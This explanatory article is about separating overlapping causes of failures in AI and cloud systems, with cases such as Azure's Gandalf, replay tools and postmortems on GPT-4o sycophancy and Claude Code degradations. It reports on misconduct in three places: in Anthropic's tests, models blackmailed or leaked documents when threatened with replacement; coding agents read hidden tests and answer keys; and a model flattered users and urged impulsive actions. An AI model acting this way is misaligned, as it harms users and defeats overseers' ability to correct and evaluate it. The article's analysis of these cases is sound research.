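Adding agents can also unintentionally change another factor. *Theory of Scene* (2026) simulated 5 to 100 agents drawing on a shared pool that could hold 100 units. Every existing method it tested had nearly collapsed by 50 agents. But the pool stayed the same size, so the amount each agent could safely take fell from ten units with 5 agents to half a unit with 100. The collapse may be due to crowding, scarcity or both, and increasing the pool in proportion to the number of agents would separate the two effects.

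Laboratory experiments can have the same problem as deployments that change in several ways at once. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) had agents compete for limited places. Larger models exceeded the capacity 72.5% of the time and smaller ones 53.8%, while agents deciding by coin toss would have done so 31.25% of the time. The 43 runs also varied several other factors, including the agents' assigned personalities, and the researchers acknowledge that isolating the effect of model size would require a full factorial design.

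### Goal conflict and the threat of replacement

Anthropic's tests of agentic misalignment, published in June 2025, examined two reasons an agent might have for harming the company it works for, separately and together. Sixteen models from several developers acted as email agents at fictional companies. In some versions, the company's plans conflicted with the agent's assigned goal; in others, the agent learned that it would be replaced; the rest had both conditions or neither. With neither, the models almost always behaved harmlessly, but either one alone was enough for some models to blackmail an employee or leak documents.

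As with the invented developer's rates, an interaction here can result from the choice of scale. If each reason alone led to harm in 60% of runs and the two acted independently, both together would lead to harm in 84% of runs (1 − 0.4²). Adding the separate effects would predict 120%, which is impossible. Anthropic also built the scenarios to leave the agent few harmless ways to reach its goal, so the rates can't be used to predict how often harm would occur in ordinary use.

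### Using laboratory results in a live expansion

Kim and colleagues' completion rates show that an average effect can depend heavily on the mix of conditions it covers. A company whose customers bring only financial analysis and planning tasks might have to choose between a single agent and a centralised team.

| Share of tasks that are financial | Single agent completes | Centralised team completes |
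|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52% | 35% |
| 50% | 46% | 46% |
| 80% | 39% | 56% |

A company with an even mix of tasks would find no difference in its own test. If it then opened the system to a new audience that mostly wanted planning, the team would look like the worse choice. A developer that knows the result for each type of task can recalculate the average for its own mix, provided the new audience's tasks resemble those in the laboratory. It can't do this if the experiment reports only averages.

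Participants in these experiments also differ from live users. Hackenburg and colleagues paid theirs to talk about politics for a few minutes, and none of these experiments randomised access for a new audience. Live users can leave when bored or come back for years, and some are attackers who adapt their methods, which a fixed set of test attacks does not reproduce.

Agents may also have different incentives in a test than in deployment. Coding teams of eight agents in *When Agents Coordinate* read an average of 38.8 files per run, only about 15 of them from their own workspace. Most of the others were the reference solution, the hidden tests, and files from other runs. A customer's project usually has no answer key, so some of the misconduct seen in an experiment may result from how the experiment is scored, and an agent that finds the answers may look more capable than it is.

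Laboratory tests still need far smaller samples, because researchers can make failures common. Suppose the invented developer sends its assistant a simulated attack in every run, and the attack succeeds 10% of the time in three combinations of features and 20% of the time in the fourth. Detecting that interaction with 80% power takes about 340 runs per combination, or 1,350 in total. At the live rates of 10 and 20 incidents per million sessions, the same comparison took 15.7 million sessions in total.

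The smaller test would show that the combination makes the assistant easier to attack. It wouldn't give the live incident rate, which also depends on how often real users meet such attacks and how often other safeguards stop them. If attacks reach one session in 10,000, the two success rates correspond to 10 and 20 incidents per million sessions. If attacks reach one session in a million, the rates correspond to 0.1 and 0.2 incidents per million sessions, too few for the combination to explain the developer's 80 incidents a week.

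## Matching faults to changes from deployment logs

Incidents often rise before anyone has set up an experiment. The developer then has to compare a record of what changed, when and for whom, with a record of what went wrong, when and where. From these records, the developer can separate the effects of changes that nobody randomised, provided the changes reached different places at different times. For example, if one machine got an update on Monday and another on Thursday, and each began to fail within an hour of its own update, heavy Monday traffic is a poor explanation.

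Cloud companies have had to develop this method because their changes constantly overlap. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the software of the same name that monitors updates to Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Azure's teams carried out more than 300 rollouts a day, and about 45% of its clusters (groups of machines) received several in a day. Each rollout spread in stages, from test environments to quiet regions and then to busy ones, and more than a fifth took over 1,000 minutes. When faults appear, the software has to determine whether a rollout caused them and which one to stop.

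### Separating a burst of faults from the background

Machines in a large cloud fail constantly for reasons unrelated to updates. Li and colleagues call these failures ambient faults. In one case, defective firmware stopped software containers on more than 200 clusters from starting, both before and after an operating system update. An engineer who looked only at the hour after the update would have blamed the update.

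Gandalf first groups error messages into types, ignoring details such as customer IDs. For each type, it forecasts the hourly count from the previous 30 days and flags any hour when the count differs from the forecast by more than four standard deviations. This works for faults that occur in large numbers, but the invented developer's incidents are too rare. Even a week with 20 incidents, twice the original 10, would not count as an anomaly. The developer would have to apply the method to warning signs such as blocked actions instead.

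### Ranking the suspects

The next step uses the order of events on each machine. Gandalf counts a fault as a vote against every update the machine had already received, and as a veto for every update that arrived later, since an update can't cause a fault that came before it. It adds these up across all machines, measuring time from the moment the update reached each one. *P*₁, *P*₂ and *P*₃ are the votes within 1, 24 and 72 hours of the update, *P*₄ is the votes over the whole period since, and *B* is the vetoes from the 72 hours before. The update's score is

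Σ *w*ᵢ log((*P*ᵢ − *B* + 1)/(*B* + 1))

summed over the windows in which votes outnumber vetoes. The weights *w*ᵢ are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so faults soon after an update count most.

For example, suppose 40 machines receive update X and, 30 hours later, update Y. They have one fault ten hours before X, 16 in the first hour after Y, and another 16 later that day. With logarithms to base 2 (the base doesn't affect the ranking), the scores are:

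| Update | Votes in 1 hour | In 24 hours | In 72 hours | Since the update | Vetoes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0 | 32 | 32 | 1 | 12 |
| Y | 16 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 1 | 52 |

Y is the main suspect. If 31 faults had instead occurred on the machines in the 72 hours before Y, its score would be −28, because the faults after the update would look like a continuation of the earlier ones.

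Gandalf then checks location by dividing the number of faulty machines that received the update in the period by the number of all faulty machines. It drops an update if this share is below a threshold, which Li and colleagues set at 0.8 in their evaluation. At that threshold, it would drop an update that reached only 20 of 40 faulty machines, a share of 0.5. A high share is weak evidence that an update caused the faults, because an update that went to every machine has a share of 1 whether or not it did any harm.

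Gandalf attributes the fault to the remaining update with the highest score. It also multiplies the score by a factor that shrinks exponentially with time, from 1 to a floor of 0.2. Without this factor, it could attribute a new fault to an earlier rollout that caused a similar one, even if engineers had already fixed that bug.

If X and Y had reached every machine at the same minute, their votes, vetoes and shares would be identical, and the scores couldn't separate them. The invented developer has this problem because it opened the assistant to a new audience and added browsing for everyone on the same day. Staggering the two changes would have given the method differences to compare, although the order of Azure's rollouts isn't random. Busy regions come last, so a fault that appears only under heavy load may first show up late in a rollout.

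### Stopping a rollout, and what 100% recall means

When the analysis attributes faults to an update, a separate classifier decides whether the rollout should continue, based on how many clusters, machines and customers the faults affect. The classifier is trained on past cases with feedback from the teams responsible. One version of the analysis covers the hour before and after each update and takes about five minutes. Another takes about three hours but covers 30 days, so it can find slower failures.

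Li and colleagues report that Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in 2018 among rollouts to the data plane, the software on the machines that run customers' programs. They report that 92.4% of its alarms were correct (its precision) and that it caught 100% of the real problems (its recall).

Calculating recall requires knowing how many problems the system missed. Li and colleagues count a miss only if a bad rollout caused an outage in the three most serious categories, and they found none. This count leaves out bad rollouts that caused minor trouble and serious outages that investigators wrongly blamed on hardware. Even if investigators had noticed every miss, zero misses alongside 155 catches would be compatible with a true miss rate of about 2%, by the rule of three.

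Gandalf's recall for the control plane, the services that manage the cloud, depends heavily on how recall is defined. Gandalf raised 39 alarms over more than 1,200 regional deployments. Two were false, and it missed two real problems. Precision was therefore 37/39, or 94.9%, as reported. Recall by the usual definition is also 37/39, but Li and colleagues report 99.8%. That figure matches the share of all deployments in which Gandalf did not miss a problem, and the great majority of those deployments had no problem.

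Removing the time decay from the method cut precision by 58.8% and recall by 12.7%, and removing the vetoes cut precision by 8.7%. Checking location raised precision by 77%. The vetoes and the time weights improved precision much less without the location check and the decay.

### Delayed faults and joint causes

Some faults appear long after the change that caused them. Li and colleagues show one that emerged more than 32 hours after a deployment, with no obvious spike. These faults usually need a trigger, such as a customer opening a particular folder. In another case, machines crashed between 24 and 72 hours after an update to a network program, while many other updates were under way. Gandalf correctly identified the network update as the cause. The update had installed a new driver but left old firmware on one version of the hardware.

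Delayed faults are harder to trace when another change triggers them. One update accidentally deleted an important folder, but machines began to fail only after a customer updated the guest operating system, which used that folder. Gandalf attributed the failures to the operating system update. The stepwise plan produces the same error, attributing an interaction to whichever change came last.

Blaming the last change can still lead to a good decision. During an update to a disk service in southern France, Gandalf raised an alarm about a bug that another component had introduced but only the new disk service exposed. The alarm was useful, and only three customer subscriptions were affected. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the component their method identifies may be the trigger rather than the root cause. An engineer can start with the trigger to limit the damage, but also needs to find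 the root cause to know whether the next rollout is safe.

### From ranking changes to estimating effects

Meta has since automated much of the investigation that follows an alert. *DrP* (Somani, Talwar et al., 2025) describes a platform on which more than 300 teams have turned their troubleshooting steps into programs, and which runs about 50,000 analyses a day. One of its tools ranks thousands of changes to code and settings as possible causes, based on how closely each matches the alert in time, whether the text of the change resembles the problem, and information about the engineer on call. The text can help distinguish changes released in the same minute, because their descriptions may be very different.

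Incidents investigated with DrP took 20% less time to resolve on average than those investigated without it. Teams chose whether to use the platform, though, and those with repetitive incidents had the most to gain from automating their investigations. Such incidents may also be easier to resolve. The comparison doesn't show how often the top-ranked change was the cause.

*Causal Software Engineering* (Pietrantuono, Giamattei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a good match in time can mislead. A team releases a new policy for retrying failed requests, and delays fall within the hour. A monitoring dashboard attributes the improvement to the release. But during the same hour, another service gained capacity and some traffic moved away from a busy region, and either change could have shortened the delays. When the team repeats the rollout without the extra capacity, delays rise and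 an incident follows.

They propose that developers record what else changed around the time of each release, then estimate the release's effect by comparing periods in which those other conditions were similar. This is a plan for future tools and has not been tested. It also requires that the recorded changes did not always happen together. If extra capacity had accompanied every release, there would be no period with one and not the other, which is the same problem as the empty columns in the invented example.

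### An interview agent with three deployments

Investigators have less evidence to work with for AI agents than for cloud machines, because a company often changes one agent for all its users at once. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an agent that conducts live job interviews for micro1, a recruitment firm. Reviewers scored 2,611 recordings, in 14 batches about two weeks apart, on nine aspects such as delays and conversation structure. The researchers combined the scores into a quality index, measured in standard deviations, and separately tracked critical failures such as dropped sessions.

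The firm deployed changes to the live agent three times between March and August 2026. In the same period, the supplier of the underlying model launched a new version. The agent used a fixed version of that model, so the launch should have had no effect, which makes it a useful check. For each date, Zhang and Esposito compared the two batches after it with the two before, adjusting for who scored them.

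| Event | Change in quality index | Change in critical failures (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 April, deployment | +0.20 | +4.70 |
| 23 April, vendor's launch | +0.02 | +3.97 |
| 16 July, deployment | 0.00 | −0.75 |
| 29 July, deployment | +0.12 | −0.73 |

The index rose by 0.20 at the April deployment and by only 0.02 at the launch eleven days later, which seems to support the deployment as a cause, but the two comparisons share three of their four batches. The batch of 13 April, for example, counts as "after" for the deployment and "before" for the launch. If the deployment had raised the index by a lasting 0.20, and the batches had equal weight, the launch comparison would have shown a rise of about 0.10 instead of 0.02. Either the gain faded or chance moved the scores. Critical failures rose almost as much around the launch as around the deployment, but Zhang and Esposito warn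 that the overlap makes that figure unreliable.

The April result has a p-value of 0.008 if every recording counts as an independent observation, and 0.29 if the errors are clustered by batch. Anything that affects a whole fortnight, such as a different mix of candidates, shifts all of that batch's recordings together, so scoring more of them can't average it out. The comparison therefore has effectively four observations. Zhang and Esposito consider neither p-value reliable with so few batches and treat the changes only as rough magnitudes.

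Even a reliable estimate that the fault began with the April deployment would leave several possible causes. In that deployment, the firm introduced a new voice model, rewrote the software that selects how text becomes speech, and rewrote much of the prompt. It made all three changes at the same time for every candidate, so neither timing nor location can show which one was responsible.

The largest shift in the index, a rise of 0.34, came between the batches of 21 May and 1 June, about seven weeks after the previous deployment. The live agent's change log did not explain it. Zhang and Esposito suggest that the firm may have changed settings it kept outside the log, the vendor may have updated the model without renaming it, or the interviews may have changed. A method that only ranks logged changes would have returned a wrong answer or none.

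The audience and volume also changed. The share of interviews for software jobs rose from 17% in March to 27% in May, the share of applicants who came through referrals fell from 79% for April's job postings to 44% for August's, and the number of interviews nearly doubled between March and September. A reviewer who joined in May scored 0.79 standard deviations lower than the original reviewer, so the raw scores looked flat even though the adjusted index rose by 0.53 between March and August. Zhang and Esposito could correct for the difference because both reviewers had scored recordings from the same batches.

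### Rerunning a failure with one part changed

With language models, a developer can test a suspected cause more directly than by looking at timing. In controlled replay, the developer gives the system the input from the failed conversation again with one component changed, such as the old model in place of the new one, and checks whether the failure recurs.

*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses replay to investigate failures of a customer service agent for food delivery. When AI reviewers confirm a failure, the system collects the full conversation, the tool results, the agent's instructions, and recent changes to them. Where feasible, it then reruns the case, separately varying the model, the prompt and written procedures, and the tools or surrounding software. If the model was at fault, the case becomes training data, while a faulty procedure or tool goes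 to the people who maintain it. If replay can't isolate the cause, the case keeps the label "multi-cause or unknown". Sorting failures by cause prevents the developer from training the model to work around a broken tool.

Changing one part at a time misses the same kinds of faults in replay as in any other test. Suppose a company replaced both the model and the prompt, and a conversation now fails.

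| Rerun with | If the failure needs both changes | If either change is enough |
|---|---|---|
| New model, new prompt | Fails | Fails |
| Old model, new prompt | Succeeds | Fails |
| New model, old prompt | Succeeds | Fails |
| Old model, old prompt | Succeeds | Succeeds |

Restoring one component, like switching browsing off in the invented example, can fix a failure that required both changes, or fix nothing when either change alone is enough to cause the failure. Running all four combinations of the old and new components distinguishes these cases, and replay lets investigators do this without exposing customers to the risky combination.

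Models don't always give the same reply to the same input, so each combination needs repeated runs. If a failure recurs in 30% of reruns, five reruns will all succeed 17% of the time even if nothing has been fixed. Ten reruns reduce that chance to about 3%.

A replay also has to start at the right point. Jiang and colleagues cut each conversation at the agent's first mistake and keep the exact input the agent had at that moment. They leave out the customer's later messages because those responded to the mistake and would not make sense after a different reply.

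Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that attribution relies partly on a model's judgment, and they do not report how accurate it is. Replay also has not separated the effects of model and software changes in their own results. The rate of confirmed failures fell from 6.42% to 1.97% over five rounds of training, but changes to the surrounding software overlapped with the new model versions, so they don't attribute the whole decline to the model. They avoid this problem by comparing each version with the older commercial model over the same period.

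### What replay leaves out

Replay starts from failures, so it can show the harm a change caused but not the harm it prevented. If a new prompt causes 20 failures and prevents 30, rerunning the failures will reveal only the 20 and make the prompt look harmful. To measure the net effect, the developer would have to rerun a random sample of all conversations with both prompts.

Replay also holds the user fixed. Jiang and colleagues sort causes into the model, its instructions, the tools and surrounding software, the system that judges failures, and infrastructure. None of these categories covers a change in who uses the agent or how much they use it. If a new group of customers asks questions that the model handles badly, replay will correctly find that the model makes the mistake, which helps with the repair but doesn't explain why failures rose. Growth in use is even harder to detect, because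 a rerun in a test environment doesn't recreate an overloaded review queue or an attacker drawn by the system's popularity.

Suppose 90% of the invented developer's sessions are simple, with 5 incidents per million sessions, and 10% are risky, with 55 per million. The overall rate is 10 per million. If a new audience raises the risky share to 30%, the overall rate becomes 20, although neither kind of session has become more dangerous. Replaying the failures with the old model, prompt and tools would reproduce each one at the same rate, which would rule out all the recent software changes.

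The developer could detect this by recording each session's type, calculating the incident rate for each type, and applying the old mix to the new rates. Here that would give 10 again, which suggests that the rise came from the change in the mix of sessions. Zhang and Esposito couldn't make this adjustment because the interview recordings had no identifier for the job or the candidate.

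## Developers' reports on three failures with several causes

Most people outside a company can't read its change logs or rerun its failed conversations, so they usually depend on the postmortem the company publishes about its own failure. OpenAI published one in 2025, and Anthropic published one that year and another in 2026, each about a failure in which several changes overlapped. None of these failures began when a company deliberately opened its product to new users. The changes were to training, servers and settings, but investigators faced the same problem as in the invented example of a developer that added a new audience and a browsing feature.

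### GPT-4o, April 2025

On 24 April, OpenAI began replacing GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, with an updated version, and it finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. Researchers call a model's tendency to please and agree with users sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

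OpenAI often tests small changes to the training process separately, then combines them into one model and evaluates the result. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data with others that OpenAI did not list. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to produce replies that score well on a weighted set of such signals. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

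An invented case shows how that could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply 1 point higher than a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering reply 0.6 higher. Adding either new signal alone leaves the honest reply ahead by 0.4, so training still rewards honesty, but adding both puts the flattering reply ahead by 0.2, so training rewards flattery. The harm appears in the model's behaviour only when both signals are present, even though their rewards just add up. OpenAI did not publish the weights it gave its signals, so the example shows only that its explanation is possible.

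OpenAI wrote that each change "had looked beneficial individually", but its deployment process had no test for sycophancy. One change could have made the model much more sycophantic by itself and still looked beneficial, so the statement doesn't show that the changes interacted. The published evidence fits one harmful change, several small harms that added up, or a harm that arose only from the combination. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said only that each change may have played a part.

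The offline evaluations that OpenAI did run generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test liked the new model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the users' positive response.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how OpenAI chose this version, based on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many candidates with slightly different recipes and A/B tested a handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. Users preferred the one known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. If users like flattery, choosing the most popular candidate tends to select the most flattering one.

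Those candidates could also have helped separate the causes. If some contained the new reward signal and others did not, OpenAI could have compared sycophancy across them, much as in a fractional factorial test. It has not published such a comparison.

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users got the old version first and paying users got it later on 29 April. The rollback removed all the update's changes at once, so even a complete recovery could not have shown which of them had caused the flattery.

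The recovery was also incomplete. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored, a late-March one called GG, was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, but going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. An A/B test of HH against GG can measure only what HH added, because any sycophancy the two versions share cancels out.

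On 29 April, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Three days later, OpenAI instead described several changes acting together. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams who examined HH's ingredients traced the problem to too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. This conclusion is firmer and simpler than the one OpenAI published, but the article does not describe how the teams reached it.

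OpenAI also noted that many more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. A model does more damage by encouraging a person in crisis than by flattering someone about a spreadsheet, so some of the harm may have come from this change in use, which rolling back the model could not reverse.

### Later tests of the suspected causes

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) have since tested causes similar to those OpenAI suspected, though not the April update itself. *From Preference Data to Personalization* measured inappropriate agreement, meaning agreement with a user's claim that calls for correction.

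The researchers first looked at three collections of human judgments about which of two replies is better. People preferred the more agreeable reply more often, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. Much of this preference was for agreement with valid claims. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, people favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where real users vote on replies to their own questions, but favoured the less agreeable reply by 2.3 points in a collection designed to represent diverse values across five countries. Chatbot Arena resembles ChatGPT's thumbs ratings more closely, so this gives OpenAI's suspicion some support. But the researchers did not train a model on these judgments, so the result does not show how much sycophancy such training would produce.

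In a second experiment, they trained a small model with an AI judge that scored replies for qualities such as supportiveness. They chose 20 qualities that were likely to favour flattery, and for each one they wrote one version of the judge's instructions that emphasised it and another that emphasised its opposite. The rate of inappropriate agreement was higher with the instructions that emphasised the qualities than with those that emphasised their opposites, by 0.34 points after 10 training steps and 2.95 points after 1,000. Training can therefore amplify a weak pressure towards agreement. Another 20 qualities, chosen at random, had effects in both directions.

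The largest effect came from personal information of the kind a memory feature supplies. Adding a short profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 points across 14 models, including GPT-4o. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. These results suggest that memory can broadly increase sycophancy, although the profiles were synthetic and the questions were written to invite agreement. OpenAI had said it had no evidence of such an effect.

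The researchers also placed long conversations between the profile and the question. The table shows the change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points, compared with asking the question without any added context.

| Conversation before the question | Without profile | With profile | Added by the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +6.97 | 6.97 |
| Maths, science and coding | −1.45 | +2.42 | 3.87 |
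| Personal conversation matching the profile | about +1.7 | +3.53 | 1.82 |

If the effects added up, the profile and the matching conversation together would raise the rate by about 8.7 points, but they raised it by only 3.53. The length of the conversation may be part of the reason, since even the technical conversation reduced the effect of the profile. A long conversation about the user's life may also make the profile redundant.

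Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied each source of pressure separately and did not combine a feedback-based reward with memory, so the combination that OpenAI suspected has not been publicly tested.

### Anthropic's servers, August and September 2025

Users began reporting worse answers from Claude in early August 2025. By late August the reports were frequent and persistent enough that Anthropic opened an investigation, which found three separate bugs in the systems that run its models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives the dates of the bugs.

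| Bug | Began | Models affected | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Fix began 4 September and reached every platform by 18 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 28 August for the Opus models, 2 September for Sonnet 4 |
| Compiler bug | 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both) | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3, undated for Sonnet 4 |

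The routing error sent some ordinary requests to servers set up for very long inputs, where the answers were worse. At first it affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it balanced load between servers, and the share rose to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

The load-balancing change would presumably have been harmless if the routing had worked properly. The routing error alone affected 0.8% of requests and the two together affected 16%, so about 15 of the 16 percentage points came from the interaction. Anyone comparing the days before and after 29 August would have blamed the load-balancing change, and reversing it would have lowered the share of affected requests again without fixing the routing error. Anthropic repaired the routing.

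About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in this period had at least one message go to the wrong servers. Even a 0.8% error rate would give someone who sends 44 requests a 30% chance of at least one misrouted request if the errors were independent. But follow-up messages in a conversation usually went to the same server as the first, so the errors were not independent. Some users had one bad answer after another while others noticed nothing, and Anthropic received contradictory reports.

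The corrupted output was easier to recognise. A faulty setting on one type of chip occasionally made Claude put Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer, or obvious syntax errors in code. Anthropic's first public notice, quoted at the time by Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI tools, covered only part of the trouble. In it, Anthropic wrote that a single software rollout had degraded Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours, ending early on 28 August. That period matches the corrupted output, which continued in Sonnet 4 for another five days.

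In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the software for one type of chip sometimes dropped the most likely next word, and they added a workaround. The following August they removed it, believing they had fixed the root cause. This exposed the compiler bug, a separate fault in a shortcut for finding the most likely words quickly, which the workaround had hidden for months. The bug depended on details such as how many requests the chip processed together and whether debugging tools were on, so trying to observe it could make it disappear.

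Anthropic's benchmarks did not show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the engineers did not immediately connect them to the load-balancing change made that day.

The problems differed in where they occurred and what symptoms they produced, which helped to separate the causes. For example, the output corruption and the compiler bug did not affect Claude on Amazon's and Google's cloud services, and only the output corruption put foreign characters into English text. The engineers also isolated the compiler bug in a small test program that gave wrong results on the affected chips and correct ones on ordinary processors.

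Anthropic could not reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4 but withdrew the suspect code from that model as a precaution. For Opus 3, it relied on user reports that were compatible with the bug. Sonnet 4 did have the other two bugs, so its recovery does not show whether the compiler bug had harmed it too. Anthropic published the share of requests that the routing error affected but not how much worse the answers were. Readers therefore cannot tell from the postmortem how many of the complaints each bug caused.

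### Claude Code, March and April 2026

The next spring, users complained that Claude Code had become forgetful and careless. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traced the complaints to three changes.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium because long thinking had made the program seem frozen. Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April, after users said they preferred better answers to faster ones.

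On 26 March, Anthropic began clearing Claude's old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The program should have done this once, when the user came back, but a bug repeated it on every later turn, so Claude kept losing the reasoning behind its earlier edits. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April and believes it also explains complaints that users were reaching their usage limits too quickly.

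On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude's system prompt to keep text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. It removed the instruction on 20 April. The table shows when each change was active.

| Dates | Medium effort by default | Caching bug | Word limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–25 March | Yes | – | – |
| 26 March–6 April | Yes | Yes | – |
| 7–9 April | – | Yes | – |
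| 10–15 April | – | – | – |
| 16–19 April | – | – | Yes |

Together with the weeks before 4 March, these dates cover all four combinations of the effort setting and the caching bug. A developer with a reliable measure of each session's quality could in principle estimate both effects and their interaction. But the caching bug ran without the lower default for only three days, and other things were changing too. Anthropic's head of growth said usage patterns had "changed fundamentally" since the company designed its subscription plans, according to Fortune (2026).

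Anthropic introduced the word limit after reversing the other two changes, but on the same day it released a new model, Claude Opus 4.7. If coding got worse that week, either the limit or the model could have caused it. Anthropic's *Changelog* also lists new versions of Claude Code on 17 and 18 April.

#### Why Anthropic took weeks to find the causes

Anthropic began investigating in early March but could not at first distinguish the reports from normal variation in user feedback. Its own staff were not all using the public version of Claude Code. Two unrelated experiments then hid the caching bug. One, which ran only inside the company, changed how the servers queued messages. The other changed how the program displayed Claude's reasoning. Like the old workaround for the compiler, it prevented the symptom without removing the fault, and it did so in most command-line sessions, so the engineers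 missed the bug even when they tested the public version.

Triggering the bug also required an hour's pause, which automated tests seldom include. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

While the bug was still active, Anthropic gave users an explanation that did not mention it. On 6 April, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team pointed to two changes that would have reduced Claude's thinking. He was writing in *Issue*, a thread on the forum Hacker News about a long complaint by Claude Code users. The changes were the lower default effort and adaptive thinking, which was introduced on 9 February and lets the model decide how long to think.

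The thread was about an audit that Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD, had published on GitHub. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that the audit covered 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from reading files before changing them to editing first. According to TechRadar, the audit also counted cases in which Claude gave up early, dodged responsibility or asked for unnecessary permission, and these rose from zero in early March to about ten a day.

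The audit's dates are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's list of causes. The audit found that Claude's thinking had dropped by about 67% in late February, before any of the three changes. Cherny mentioned two changes, but only adaptive thinking had begun by then, and the postmortem does not list it as a cause. A commenter who claimed to have written the report said that Claude had been thinking far less for a month, even at maximum effort and with adaptive thinking switched off. The lower default effort would not explain that, and the caching bug had been running for only eleven days.

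But the evidence in the audit is also weak. In February, Anthropic had begun hiding Claude's reasoning from the screen, and Cherny said this also removed it from the transcripts stored on users' computers. The transcripts the audit relied on therefore changed at around the same time as the behaviour they were meant to measure. Another commenter saw a "huge confounding variable" in the large amounts of code that the team's many agents were adding, because a messier codebase could have made Claude perform worse even if Claude had not changed. The count of ten a day could also have come from more sessions.

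One user in the thread said that Claude performed as before once he set effort to maximum and turned adaptive thinking off. This resembles an ablation, but he changed two settings and may also have cleared the caching bug. Restarting Claude Code cleared that bug, and he may have restarted it to apply the settings.

Independent benchmarks did not settle the matter either. One commenter cited a public tracker run by MarginLab that showed no problem. Earlier in 2026, *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking*, by qwesr123, had reported that the same tracker showed a statistically significant drop of about 4% over a month. That was before any of the changes Anthropic later identified. A benchmark that runs each task without a long pause would miss the caching bug no matter how many tasks it ran.

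#### What the ablation found

The word limit had passed several weeks of internal testing. When complaints continued, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt to see what each contributed (an ablation), using a broader set of evaluations. In one evaluation, the word limit caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

Because the older model was affected too, the drop could not have come only from the launch of Opus 4.7. Anthropic did not say how many evaluations it ran, and with enough of them one will show a drop by chance. A drop in both models makes chance a less likely explanation, unless both runs used the same few tasks.

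If a model completes 60% of coding tasks without the line and 57% with it, detecting an effect of this size with 80% power takes about 4,200 independent tasks for each version of the prompt. Giving both versions the same tasks reduces the number needed, because some tasks are easy or hard for either version.

Anthropic says the line hurt coding "in combination with other prompt changes". It did not name those changes or publish a test of the line without them, so the line may have been harmless by itself.

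### What rollback and ablation can identify

A rollback identifies a cause only if it reverses one change and nothing else changes. OpenAI reversed several changes at once. Anthropic reversed its three Claude Code changes on separate dates, which is more informative, but it restored the effort setting while the caching bug was still active. Users affected by both would have noticed only a partial improvement on 7 April and might have concluded that effort was not the problem.

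Reversing one change measures its effect plus its interactions with everything still in place, as the last step of a stepwise expansion does. A company deciding what to remove needs that combined figure, and a developer can estimate it in a laboratory by ablation, without changing anything for users. But as in replay, removing one change at a time fails to identify the cause when either of two changes is enough to produce the harm on its own.

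Ablation also needs an evaluation that detects the harm. OpenAI could have removed each change in the April update in turn and found nothing, because it wasn't measuring sycophancy. Anthropic's original evaluations did not detect the effect of the word limit.

A good evaluation is not sufficient either. Anthropic's internal tests before 4 March showed that medium effort gave slightly worse results with much less delay, and the company considered this a good trade for most users. It had measured the difference but misjudged how much it mattered.

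### How far to trust a company's own account

Developers have the logs, the old versions and the engineers' notes, so they can investigate in ways outsiders cannot. The three postmortems also contain admissions that a company has little reason to invent. OpenAI said it overruled its testers, and Anthropic said it could not reproduce one of the bugs it suspected.

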